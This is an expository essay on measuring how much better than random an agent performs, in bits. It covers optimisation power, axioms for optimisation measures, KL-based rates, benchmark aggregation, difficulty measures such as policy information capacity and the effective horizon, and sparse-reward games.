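If random play gets the highest possible score with probability p_best, no agent can earn more than −log₂ p_best bits. This limit is 3 bits in the maze. In the tea-tasting test, a woman who identifies every cup correctly earns 6.1 bits with eight cups and 9.9 with twelve. A perfect agent in the maze therefore earns fewer bits than a mediocre agent that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly.

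Ties lower the ceiling. If four of the eight exits shared the top prize, the best agent in the world would earn 1 bit.

The measure of goal-directedness from MacDermott and colleagues also has a ceiling, which for an agent that makes several decisions is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. The mouse has one decision with two options, so its ceiling is 1 bit, which it reaches by always going towards the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues observe that the score can be higher in a larger decision problem because there is more opportunity to see evidence of a goal.

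They also tested what happens when a task gets easier. In CliffWorld, a walker crosses a grid of 40 squares to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while gusts of wind sometimes push it towards the edge. They enlarged the goal from one square to up to four squares along each of two edges, and measured the goal-directedness of a perfect strategy at each size. It fell as the goal grew, because more strategies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate effort.

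The score stayed high when a program inferred the goal from the walker's behaviour. The perfect walker always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks strongly directed towards those squares in particular. Those squares are a harder target than the whole goal, so reaching them counts for more.

A tester could divide an agent's bits by the task's ceiling. The agent at the second-best exit would then get 2/3, and a perfect agent would get 1 on every task. But this overcorrects, because calling a single coin toss correctly would also earn 1, the same as a perfect score on a 1,000-question exam.

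### Two locks

Two tasks can have the same length and ceiling but differ enormously in difficulty. For example, two locks might each have 50 switches that can be up or down. Each lock opens for only one of the 2^50 settings, so a random setting opens it with probability 2^−50, and opening it earns 50 bits.

Suppose two locks each have 50 two-position switches. One lock is silent, and a burglar who tries one new setting every second will need about 18 million years on average to open it. The other lock clicks whenever a switch moves into its correct position. The burglar flips each switch once and flips it back if it doesn't click. This takes about 75 flips on average and never more than 100, so at one flip per second the lock opens in under two minutes.

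Anyone who can hear could open the clicking lock, but perhaps nobody could open the silent one without the code. The tail probability is the same for both locks because it depends only on how many settings work, not on what a player can learn along the way. Search efficiency, the ratio of blind search time to the agent's time, doesn't solve this problem if the blind searcher ignores the clicks.

A baseline that uses the clicks does give different results for the two locks. One such baseline picks switches at random but never touches one that has clicked. It always opens the clicking lock within 100 flips, so an agent that does the same scores 0 bits. At the silent lock, the baseline has no clicks to use and tries at most 101 settings in 100 flips, so an agent that opens that lock within 100 flips scores more than 43 bits. This result is sensible, but the tester had to know in advance that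 clicks are useful. On most real tasks, nobody has a complete list of the clues that an unskilled player would notice.

Jordan and colleagues avoid the need for such a list by replacing random strategies with the learning programs under comparison, each run many times. A program's *performance percentile* is the weighted average, over all the programs, of the share of runs that do no better. If the programs can learn from clicks, opening the clicking lock will be routine and earn a middling percentile. Difficulty then means how lucky those programs would have to be to reach a given score.

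*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar scale, on which a score of 0.25 means that 25 per cent of all test runs in the same environment did worse.

The disadvantage of these scales is that an agent's score depends on which other agents were tested. Bellemare and colleagues had this problem with a scale on which the best of five learning programs gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In the game Venture, a program called BASS scored 1.0, although none of the five came close to a human's score. Comparing an agent with other agents gives a better idea of difficulty than comparing it with random strategies, but only relative to those agents. The advantage of random strategies is that a tester can publish them once and keep the same zero point permanently.

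### Six requirements

In 2023, before the work on goal-directedness, MacDermott and a co-author tried to work out which measure would be right for any task. They did this in a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. The measure takes three inputs: the default distribution over outcomes, the distribution that results from the agent's action, and the utility of each outcome. They listed six formal requirements:

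1. Small changes to the inputs never make the measure jump.
2. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding the same number to all the utilities makes no difference.
4. The measure is zero when the agent's expected utility equals the default's.
5. Higher expected utility always gives a higher measure.
6. If an agent chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, its measure is the average of the measures of the two actions, and likewise for other odds.

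A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure should be interesting and not weird. They hoped to do for optimisation what Claude Shannon did in information theory, where he started from probabilities and derived a new quantity, information, that led to many discoveries.

They proved instead that any measure meeting the first six requirements is expected utility, shifted and rescaled. Requirement 6 makes the measure an average over outcomes, each with a fixed number. By requirement 5, these numbers rank all gambles in the same order as the utilities do. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the numbers are the utilities multiplied by a positive constant and shifted. Requirement 4 fixes the shift by setting the default's average to zero, which leaves only the unit to choose.

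One measure in this family subtracts the default's expected utility from the agent's and divides by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. The normalised score has almost the same form, with random play as the zero and human play setting the unit. It meets all six requirements as long as the human does better than random. Anyone who accepts the requirements should therefore be content with something like a normalised score and doesn't need a measure in bits. But this result doesn't help with choosing the unit, and comparison across tasks depends on that choice.

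Optimisation power meets requirements 2, 3 and 6 but fails the other three. All three failures appear in a lottery that pays £0, £3 or £4 with equal probability, where utility is the amount of money. Winning £4 scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, winning £3 scores 0.58 bits, and winning £0 scores 0 bits.

- An agent that always gets £3 earns 0.58 bits. One that gets £0 half the time and £4 the other half averages only £2 but earns 0.79 bits, so requirement 5 fails.
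- Buying an ordinary ticket changes nothing, yet it earns 0.72 bits on average, so requirement 4 fails.
- If the £3 prize rises to £3.99, winning £4 still earns 1.58 bits. When it reaches £4, the two prizes tie and the figure drops at once to 0.58, so requirement 1 fails.

These failures are less damaging than they look, because the requirements assume that utility matters, while optimisation power is based on rank. One reader questioned requirements 4 and 5. Suppose someone who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a stranger at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, requirement 5 gives it the higher measure, even though the robbery may be harder. MacDermott's side of the discussion accepted that a measure of difficulty was reasonable, but suggested that people may only want to give credit for useful optimisation.

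### The least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in AI alignment, suggested giving up requirement 6. The idea is to measure how far an agent must shift the odds to do as well as it did. For a default distribution p and another distribution q, the size of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) × log₂(q(x)/p(x))

This is the penalty from Ortega and colleagues' model, which ignores whether the odds have moved in a good direction. Garrabrant's measure deals with this by looking for the smallest shift that would do the job:

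G = min D(q‖p), over all q whose expected utility is at least the agent's

The agent that always leaves the maze by the 7-point exit has shifted the odds by 3 bits, from one in eight to certainty. A walker could also average 7 points by taking the best exit 49 per cent of the time, the second best 25 per cent, the third best 13 per cent, and so on, with the probability roughly halving at each step. That shifts the odds by only 1.01 bits, so the agent's score is 1.01, and the other 1.99 bits of its shift did not raise its average.

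The agent with the smudged map scores slightly higher on optimisation power than the one that always takes the third-best exit. On Garrabrant's measure the order is reversed. The agent with the map gets 0, because it averages no more than a coin-tosser, and the other agent gets 0.32.

If an action makes things worse than the default, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest shift that would bring the average back up to the default's. With this addition, Garrabrant's measure meets the first five requirements. But a single outcome can no longer be scored on its own, so a tester has to know how the agent behaves on average.

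Garrabrant's proposal, as MacDermott and a co-author wrote it down, reverses p and q. With the default first, an agent that always takes the best exit gets an infinite score, because it rules out seven outcomes that the default allows. With the order used here, it gets 3 bits, the same as its optimisation power. For the agent that is right 60 per cent of the time, both orders give about 0.029 bits per question.

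### Bits per trial

That 0.029 is also the limit of the last column in the table, and a theorem explains why. For the quiz, the argument needs only some counting. There are 2^n ways to answer n questions, and a random guesser is equally likely to produce any of them. The number of ways to get exactly 60 per cent right is roughly 2^(0.971n), where 0.971 is the entropy of a coin that comes up heads 60 per cent of the time. Dividing the two gives

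P(at least 60 per cent right) ≈ 2^(−0.029n)

Including scores above 60 per cent hardly changes this. Each extra correct answer reduces the number of ways by about a third or more, so the total is no more than about three times the number of ways to score exactly 60 per cent. The error in the approximation grows far more slowly than the number of questions, from about 3.7 bits at 1,000 questions to 5.4 at 10,000, so the error per question approaches zero as the quiz gets longer.

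Cramér's theorem, which the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér published in 1938, extends this to almost any kind of score. Suppose a random player's scores on separate trials are independent draws from a distribution p that doesn't have extremely long tails. For any average a above the random player's own and below the highest possible score,

−(1/n) × log₂ P(average of n trials ≥ a) → min D(q‖p), over all q with average at least a

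The right-hand side is Garrabrant's measure, so the smallest shift in the odds that an agent needs is also the number of bits it gets per trial in the long run. This is because when a random player gets lucky over many trials, its scores nearly always look like draws from the distribution closest to p that has a high enough average.

The maze example fits the theorem. An agent that averages 7 points over ten walks scores 12.5 bits, or 1.25 bits per walk, against a walker that tosses a coin at every fork. With more walks, the number of bits per walk falls towards 1.01.

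The rate then doesn't depend on the length of the test. An agent that is right 60 per cent of the time has the same rate whether it answers 100 questions or a million. The rate is also much easier to estimate than a tiny tail probability. A tester needs only the agent's average and the distribution of random scores on a single trial, and doesn't have to run a random player until it does something that happens once in ten billion attempts. But the estimate is only as accurate as the measured average. After 100 questions the agent might have 55 or 65 right, which would put its estimated rate at 0.007 or 0.066.

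The measure from MacDermott and colleagues gives the same numbers when an agent faces a single choice between two options. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that does so 60 per cent of the time scores 0.029 bits. When there are several decisions, their measure adds up over all of them, so it grows with the length of the task unless a tester divides by the number of decisions. It also gives the maximum score to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, but they note that putting a minus sign on results worse than random would fix this.

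The rate doesn't solve the other problems. A yes-or-no question is still worth at most 1 bit, a walk through the maze at most 3, and both locks are worth 50. The tester must also decide what counts as a trial. This is easy for a quiz, but the moves in a chess game depend on one another, so the whole game may have to count as one trial. Some benchmarks instead use the number of actions a human takes as the unit.

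Ceilings can distort even a simple comparison. Suppose an agent knows the answers to a fifth of the questions in a quiz and guesses the rest. It gets 60 per cent right if each question has two options and 40 per cent right if each has four. Its rate is 0.029 bits per question with two options and 0.078 with four, although it knows the same share of the answers. Its normalised score is 0.2 in both cases, if the reference performer gets everything right. Bits measure how surprising the result would be for a guesser, and a guesser is less likely to do well when there are more options. The normalised score is the better measure of the share of answers an agent knows.

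### Combining tasks

A benchmark usually contains many tasks, and most readers want a single number. Adding up the bits from each task is tempting, and Fisher devised a test that does almost exactly this. If an agent is no different from random, and the tasks are independent, its p-values on k tasks behave like random numbers between 0 and 1. Let T be the sum of their negative natural logarithms. The probability of a total at least this large is

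P = e^(−T) × (1 + T + T²/2! + … + T^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

The hypothesis is that the agent does no better than random on any of the tasks, so a small P means that the agent probably has some skill on at least one of them. It doesn't show how many tasks the agent has skill on, or how much skill it has.

Suppose a benchmark consists of one quiz with 1,000 yes-or-no questions and nine quizzes with 20 each. A specialist gets 600 right on the long quiz and 10 on each short one, which is no better than guessing. A generalist gets 500 right on the long quiz, also no better than guessing, but 14 on each short one. Most people would call the generalist more capable. It beats chance on nine quizzes, with 70 per cent right on each, while the specialist beats chance on only one, with 60 per cent.

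The specialist still earns more bits, 39.7 against 38.0. Fisher's method gives it a p-value of about 1 in 24,000, compared with about 1 in 11,000 for the generalist. This order is right as a measure of evidence for skill on at least one quiz, because luck would very rarely produce 600 correct answers out of 1,000. The long quiz provides more evidence than the nine short ones together. Dividing both totals by ten doesn't change the order.

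Averaging the rates puts the generalist ahead, with 0.107 bits per question across the ten quizzes compared with 0.003 for the specialist. This average gives every quiz the same weight regardless of length, which is closer to what people mean by general ability. However, the maximum rate differs between tasks, so tasks with a higher maximum still count for more.

The specialist's 39.7 bits correspond to a probability of about one in a trillion that a random player would do at least as well on every one of the ten quizzes. Fisher's method gives a much higher probability, 1 in 24,000, because it also counts random players that make up for a bad result on one quiz with a good one on another.

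Near-duplicate tasks distort every kind of total. Jordan and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that includes many slight variants of one environment, which then has more influence than it should. Fisher's method also assumes that the tests are independent, so its p-value comes out too small if an agent that is lucky on one variant tends to be lucky on the others. Jordan and colleagues set the weights with an imaginary game in which one player picks an algorithm to get a high score, and the other picks the environment and the reference algorithm to keep that score low. The weights come from the game's equilibrium, so no algorithm can climb the ranking by doing well on a type of task that happens to be common.

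In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) decided against summarizing performance in a single number. They trained agents in XLand, a simulated world with a vast range of games, where the best possible score on one task could be many times higher than on another. An average of the raw scores would mostly reflect the tasks with large scores. Dividing each score by an estimate of the best possible score puts the tasks on one scale, but the average can still be high when agents fail completely on a small group of tasks.

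They therefore sort each agent's normalised scores from worst to best and record the scores at 51 points, from the worst to the median. One agent is better than another only if it does at least as well at all 51 points and strictly better at one or more. Because the points stop at the median, an expert on fewer than half the tasks gets no credit for them if it scores nothing on the rest. The generalist with nine good quizzes would beat the specialist under this rule. If each agent is ahead at some points, the rule ranks neither above the other.

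## Whether random performance predicts how hard a task is to learn

Researchers have used simulated robots and video games to test whether the tail probability measures difficulty, which would mean that learning algorithms struggle on tasks where random strategies rarely do well and learn quickly on tasks where they often do. The random strategies' scores predicted learning only weakly, but other information from their runs predicted it much better.

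### Difficulty as a number of draws

*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) defines a task's difficulty in terms of random search. Difficulty is the base-2 logarithm of the number of randomly drawn strategies needed for an even chance that at least one comes close to the best possible score.

In the maze, 128 strategies fix a turn at each of the seven forks. One random draw from these strategies gives an even chance of scoring at least 5 points. An even chance of at least 6, 7 or 8 points takes two, three or six draws respectively. Difficulty is the base-2 logarithm of the number of draws, so the four difficulties are 0, 1, 1.6 and 2.6 bits. For a rare result with tail probability p, an even chance takes about 0.69/p draws, so the difficulty is about half a bit less than the optimisation power.

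The same list also gives the expected score of an agent that can try a given number of strategies. Hernández-Orallo calls this an environment response curve, after the curves that exam designers use to relate a student's ability to the chance of a correct answer. Agents of similar ability get clearly different scores only where the curve is steep.

Hernández-Orallo recommends drawing simple strategies more often than complex ones. The difficulty of reaching the best score is then at most roughly the length, in bits, of the shortest program that achieves it. But looking only at the best strategy can mislead. In one invented example, the best strategy has a complexity of 30, but strategies with a complexity of 14 do almost as well.

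*Bad-Policy Density* (Abel, Allen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler measure, the share of fixed strategies that score no better than a chosen threshold. If only the two best exits of the maze count as good, the density is 0.75, which is one minus the tail probability. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses the effect of reward shaping, or adding small rewards for progress. Shaping can make a task much easier to learn without changing the share of bad strategies, just as the clicks made one of the two locks easy to open.

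### Policy information capacity

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, compared several statistics of random play with the results of real learning algorithms. Their starting point was that a task should be easy to learn if the choice of strategy makes a clear difference to the score. Policy information capacity, or PIC, measures how much knowing the strategy tells an observer about the score:

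PIC = H(score) − average of H(score | strategy)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. If one of the 128 fixed strategies for the maze is picked at random, the eight scores are equally likely, so the first term is 3 bits. The strategy determines the score, so the second term is 0 and PIC is 3 bits. If somebody reshuffled the prizes before every walk, knowing the strategy would not help predict the score, and PIC would be 0.

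PIC treats high and low scores alike. A second measure, policy-optimal information capacity or POIC, replaces the score with a yes-or-no variable for whether the attempt was optimal. An attempt counts as optimal with probability

e^((score − best score)/η)

The setting η controls how much credit an attempt gets when it falls short of the best score, and Furuta and colleagues choose the value that makes POIC largest. In the maze, POIC reaches its maximum of 0.54 bits when only the best exit earns credit. POIC would be 0 if every strategy got the same score, so by this measure a task that every strategy solves looks as hard as one that no strategy solves.

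To estimate both measures, Furuta and colleagues drew random neural networks, as in random weight guessing. For PIC, they sorted the scores into 100,000 bins, calculated the entropy of all the scores together, and subtracted the average entropy of a single network's scores. They used 56 combinations of network design and weight distribution, with 1,000 networks per combination and 1,000 episodes per network, for a total of 56 million episodes in each environment.

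The 12 environments were five classic control tasks, including CartPole and Mountain Car, and seven tasks with simulated bodies or robot arms. Furuta and colleagues ran a variety of learning algorithms on them, added some published results, and averaged the scores to measure how solvable each environment was. POIC had a correlation of 0.807 with solvability, compared with 0.372 for the variance of the random scores and −0.349 for their entropy. PIC also did worse than POIC.

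Furuta and colleagues also rated each environment by how well random search did on it. These ratings correlated at only 0.139 with the learning algorithms' results, which is poor support for using random scores to measure difficulty. But 12 environments is a small sample. The usual approximation gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.43 to 0.94 for POIC's correlation and −0.26 to 0.78 for variance's. These ranges overlap, so POIC's advantage over variance is far from certain.

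POIC and PIC also helped to choose between reward functions. On two target-reaching tasks, Furuta and colleagues tried 16 ways of rewarding progress. Both measures tended to be higher for the rewards that a learning algorithm learned more from.

### A test with robot arms

Furuta's 12 environments differ in so many ways that nobody knows their true order of difficulty. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, built six tasks whose order of difficulty is clear in advance. In each task, a robot arm has to move its tip to a target. One arm has a single 1-metre link, another has a single 1.65-metre link, and the third has two links totalling 1.65 metres. Longer links magnify errors, and a second joint makes the arm harder to control. Each arm has one version with dense rewards, which improve as the tip gets closer to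 the target, and one with sparse rewards, which improve only when it arrives.

The training results matched the expected order. A standard learning algorithm learned fastest with the short single link and slowest with two links, and it learned faster from dense rewards than from sparse ones. It failed with two links and sparse rewards until Nkhumise and colleagues added a technique for learning from missed targets.

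They then estimated PIC and POIC from 10,000 random networks for each task. Higher values should mean easier tasks, so both columns should fall from the first row to the third, and again from the fourth to the sixth:

| Rewards | Arm | PIC (thousandths) | POIC (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One link, 1 m | 4,005 | 2.63 |
| Dense | One link, 1.65 m | 4,153 | 4.11 |
| Dense | Two links | 4,200 | 0.73 |
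| Sparse | One link, 1 m | 85 | 1.96 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.65 m | 71 | 1.20 |
| Sparse | Two links | 46 | 0.95 |

Both measures ranked the sparse-reward tasks correctly by difficulty. With dense rewards, PIC ranked the tasks in exactly the reverse order, and POIC ranked the longer single-link arm as easier than the shorter one. POIC also ranked the two-link arm as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones.

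Nkhumise and colleagues suggest two reasons. Random networks may rarely produce good strategies, and they are always drawn from the same region, whereas a learning algorithm searches different regions as it improves. They propose drawing random networks from around the learner's current network at several stages of training and averaging the results.

The binning may also have distorted PIC. Each network played about 500 episodes, so its scores can fill at most about 500 of the 100,000 bins, and their estimated entropy can't exceed about 9 bits. The entropy of all the networks' scores together can reach 16.6 bits. When rewards are dense, scores rarely repeat, so PIC could be 6 or 7 bits even if all the networks were equally good. The table's PIC values for dense rewards are about 6 bits if they were computed with natural logarithms. Binning can't explain POIC's mistakes, because POIC doesn't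 use bins.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied what can be learned about each action from random play. They built BRIDGE, a set of 155 environments, 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from the Procgen games and 33 on MiniGrid puzzles. In each environment, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. They shortened some of the games so that a program could list every possible situation, up to tens of millions per environment, and calculate the best strategy exactly.

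They also calculated the value of each action under random play, which is the average score from taking that action now and acting at random afterwards. A *greedy* strategy always takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose the exits of the maze are worth 1 to 8 points from left to right. A walker that picks each turn by coin toss averages 2.5 points after first turning left and 6.5 after first turning right, so a greedy walker turns right. By making the same comparison at the next two forks, it reaches the 8-point exit.

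In a second maze, the exits are worth 8, 6, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 points, from left to right. The exits average 4.25 points after a left turn and 4.75 after a right turn, so the greedy walker turns right and misses the best exit. A walker that looks two turns ahead finds it, because turning left twice averages 7 points and no other pair of turns averages more than 6. A random walker has a 1 in 8 chance of reaching the best exit (3 bits) in both mazes, even though one maze is easier to learn.

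Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a learning algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy or GORP. At each step it tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. It plays each sequence m times, acting at random afterwards, and averages the scores. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With A actions to choose from and episodes of T steps, this takes T² × A^k × m steps in total. The *effective horizon* combines k and m in one number:

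H = k + log_A m

The definition uses the k and m that minimize H while giving GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal strategy. GORP then takes T² × A^H steps in total.

In the first maze, one walk per turn is enough, because every exit on the right is worth more than every exit on the left. Both k and m are 1, so H is 1, and GORP needs 18 steps. In the second maze, GORP finds the best exit only 44 per cent of the time with the same settings. It finds the best exit 75 per cent of the time when it looks two turns ahead, with one walk for each pair of turns. H is therefore 2, and GORP needs 36 steps.

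The greedy strategy was optimal in 104 of the 155 BRIDGE environments. Within 5 million steps, PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal strategy in 80 of those 104 (77 per cent) but in only 15 of the other 51 (29 per cent).

The effective horizon also predicted how many steps learning would take, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, another standard algorithm. The best of four older measures reached 0.69 and 0.58. The correlation between the number of steps the two algorithms needed was 0.77, so the effective horizon predicted learning time about as well as running a different learning algorithm did.

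The predictions were less accurate in absolute terms, typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. The effective horizon was 86 per cent accurate in predicting whether each algorithm would succeed at all. Always predicting success would have been right 61 per cent of the time for PPO and 75 per cent for DQN.

Unlike bad-policy density, the effective horizon changes with reward shaping. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid puzzles with extra rewards for progress. Predicted and actual changes in learning time correlated at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, so the effective horizon captured part of the effect of shaping.

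### Bad scores, useful runs

Random play can score badly and still show which next action is better. Suppose the silent lock from earlier instead displayed, after each attempt, how many of its 50 switches were correct. Random settings would have 25 switches right on average, and opening the lock would still score 50 bits.

But random attempts can also be used to find the right setting for the first switch. When the other switches are set at random, an average of 25.5 switches are correct if the first is right and 24.5 if it is wrong. A hundred attempts with the first switch in each position are usually enough to detect this difference. Doing this for each switch in turn takes 10,000 attempts and opens the lock about three times in four. The effective horizon is only about 7, although random attempts reach the best score as rarely as before.

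The real silent lock gives no such count. Random attempts almost never open it, so both positions of every switch look equally bad. Its effective horizon is close to 50, in line with an example from Laidlaw and colleagues where only one sequence of actions earns a reward.

In theory, the values of actions under random play are useful even in the silent lock. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye et al., 2025) proves that always choosing the action with the highest such value is optimal when actions have predictable results, different actions never lead to the same situation, and every ending is simply right or wrong. An action's value is then the probability that random play after it will reach a right ending. This probability is above zero only if a right ending is still reachable, so an agent that picks the highest value will keep one within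 reach whenever it can.

The proof requires exact values. For the first switch of the silent lock, these are 2^−49 and 0, which are too close to tell apart by sampling. The effective horizon reflects this difficulty because it depends on the number of runs, m.

He et al. applied the idea to mathematical reasoning, where a language model writes an answer one token at a time and a checker marks the result right or wrong. Their method beat more complicated training methods by 8.2 percentage points on single attempts at three sets of competition problems. But it starts from a pretrained model that can already write plausible solutions. Tokens drawn uniformly at random would almost never form a correct one.

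### Environments with chance

GORP memorises a sequence of actions, an approach that fails if the same action can have different results. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the BRIDGE environments unpredictable by adding a 25 per cent chance at every step that the previous action would repeat. The greedy strategy still achieved at least 95 per cent of the best possible score in more than half of these environments.

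The new algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random and trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, including in situations it hasn't seen before. It then looks ahead up to five steps. PPO solved 96 of the 155 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL succeeded in 85 per cent of the environments where both standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, did, and in none where both failed.

The number of steps SQIRL needed had a correlation of 0.83 with the number PPO needed and 0.56 with the number DQN needed, while the correlation between PPO and DQN was 0.48. This suggests that standard algorithms succeed partly because random exploration reveals which actions are better. The comparison favours SQIRL somewhat, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each environment but adjusted those of PPO and DQN only slightly.

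The effective horizon is hard to use as a practical test of difficulty because calculating it requires a complete table of situations and results. It also ignores *generalisation*, the ability to apply what worked in one situation to similar ones. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) tested older table-based measures with the same kind of omission and found them poor predictors of how well neural networks learn. The way the environment presents each situation to the agent mattered most. For example, the same maze may be harder to learn from camera images than from a list of coordinates.

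### Agents that already know something

Nearly all these experiments trained agents from scratch, so the agents' early behaviour was close to random. A pretrained agent starts with knowledge that random play doesn't reflect. Laidlaw and colleagues studied this case in 82 BRIDGE environments by starting PPO from strategies trained on human data or on similar environments. When they calculated the effective horizon using the pretrained strategy instead of random play, it accurately predicted how much pretraining would change learning time.

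*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that, when rewards were sparse, a model's initial probability of producing the desired behaviour strongly affected whether training succeeded. Models that almost never produced it at the start failed to learn.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes the ability to produce a complete solution from the ability to carry out each step. In experiments with three small language models, some versions performed every step reliably but never combined the steps into a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning didn't improve them. After modest training on worked examples that combined the steps, the models sometimes produced complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. Uniformly random tokens would solve these tasks just as rarely before and after the worked examples,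 so a random baseline would give the same estimate of difficulty in both cases.

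## When good outcomes are too rare for random play to find

Suppose a task has ten milestones worth one point each, and 10,000 random runs all score zero. One agent reaches a single milestone and another reaches all ten. No random run matched either score, so the plus-one formula gives both agents a p-value of 1/10,001, or 13.3 bits. An agent that reaches no milestone ties with every random run and gets a p-value of 1, or 0 bits. These are the only two possible results, so the test shows only whether an agent scored any points.

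The true probabilities could be very different. If a random strategy passes each milestone once in 100,000 attempts, reaching one milestone corresponds to 16.6 bits and reaching all ten corresponds to 166. A million random runs would include about ten that reach the first milestone, but nobody could do enough runs to find one that reaches the tenth.

A model can also have a fair chance of solving a problem that it has failed in every recorded attempt. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a set of problems that a language model failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Given another 128 attempts at each, the model solved about 19 per cent of them at least once. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will fail 128 times in a row more often than not.

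*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, has a similar problem estimating how likely an agent is to succeed k times in a row. The standard estimate is zero whenever an agent has fewer than k successes. When k is 5, a model that succeeded four times in 20 gets the same estimate as one that never succeeded, which leaves "little resolution across models" on difficult tasks. Raising the observed success rate to the power k separates those two models, but every model with no successes still gets an estimate of zero.

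These estimation problems disappear when a tester can calculate the probability exactly, for example by enumerating every state of a small game. But even an exact probability may reflect the length of the answer more than the skill needed to find it.

### The length of the answer

A standard keyboard can type 95 characters, including the space. Someone typing at random would produce one particular 200-character program with probability 95^−200, or about one in 3.5 × 10^395 (1,314 bits). A computer that had typed a billion programs a second since the Big Bang would have tried only about 4 × 10^26. Woodcock and Falletta's *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* examines the old claim that a monkey at a typewriter would eventually produce the works of Shakespeare, but with a finite number of monkeys and a finite amount of time.

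Adding a 20-character comment, which the computer ignores, makes this exact text rarer by another 131 bits without changing what the program does. The choice of programming language has a similar effect. If one language uses the keyword "function" where another uses "fn", the six extra characters add 39 bits each time the keyword appears.

Length is a poor guide to skill. In a program that prints a 150-character sentence copied from the instructions, that sentence alone adds 985 bits, while a 40-character formula that took a mathematician years to find adds only 263.

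The tail probability should count every program that works, not just the one the agent wrote. Suppose 60 characters are enough to do the job, and a comment sign after them makes the computer ignore the other 139. Those 139 characters can be anything, so they don't make success any rarer. The probability is then at least 95^−61, and the result is worth at most 401 bits instead of 1,314. Programmers can also rename variables or reorder lines, and a billion billion such variants would remove up to another 60 bits, which still leaves 341. For random typing to succeed once in a billion attempts, about 3.5 × 10^386 of the possible 200-character programs would have to work.

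Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, measured the share of random programs that work on a much smaller scale. The task was to sort a list of numbers. Stimpson built random programs from three sets of instructions and also evolved working programs by repeatedly mutating and combining the best of a population of 20. With two variables, the results were:

| Instructions | Share of random programs that work | Bits | Median generations to evolve one |
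|---|---|---|---|
| Compare-and-swap, ready-made loop | 1.3 × 10^−3 | 9.6 | 242 |
| Compare-and-swap, loops built from jumps | 2.6 × 10^−6 | 18.6 | 30,101 |
| Separate compare and swap, loops built from jumps | 3.2 × 10^−8 | 24.9 | 34,934 |

The task is the same in every row, but its value varies by 15 bits depending on the instruction set. The number of bits also doesn't consistently predict the search effort. Random programs were 80 times less likely to work with separate compare and swap instructions than with a combined one, but evolution took only slightly longer. Stimpson suspects the combined instruction hindered evolution because inserting it usually improved a program's score, even if it broke a half-built loop.

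At 20 programs per generation, evolution with the ready-made loop tested about 4,800 programs, roughly nine times as many as random sampling needs for a 50% chance of success. With the separate instructions, it tested about one-thirtieth as many as random sampling would need. Evolution tested fewer programs than random sampling needs only where random sampling did very badly.

Allowing longer programs raised the share that worked. With the ready-made loop, the share rose from 0.06 per cent at 3 instructions to 0.37 per cent at 20, but evolution took slightly longer.

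The tester also has to decide how often to draw programs of each length. In another of Stimpson's systems, about half of all possible programs had the maximum length, because each extra element roughly doubled the number of possible programs. Most evolved programs were less than half as long. *Evolving a New Feature for a Working Program* (2011) therefore gives the random programs the same mix of lengths as the working ones. This makes the comparison more sensible, but the tester must already have working programs.

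### Games with few rewards

Random play also rarely finds good outcomes in games that require a long sequence of correct actions. In a toy problem from Furuta and colleagues, the average normalised score of random strategies fell from 0.451 to 0.253 to 0.112 as the required sequence grew from one action to three. If each further action halved the score, the average would be about 0.000001 for a sequence of 20 actions.

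Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, is the best-known case. To get the first reward, a key, the player must climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of completing these five stages. They report that random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. A tester who watches 50,000 steps of random play has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no reward.

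*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) lists Montezuma's Revenge among the games where rewards are sparse and simple exploration isn't enough. *Atari-5* (2022) gives the scores researchers use to normalise results in that game, which are 0 for random play and 4,753 for an average human.

The table below compares several players on this game. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports the scores for the early learning program DQN and for the human expert and record holder, and *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports the score for Agent57. The figures in bits assume that the tester ran 100 random games and all of them scored zero.

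| Player | Score | Bits | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6.7 | 1 |
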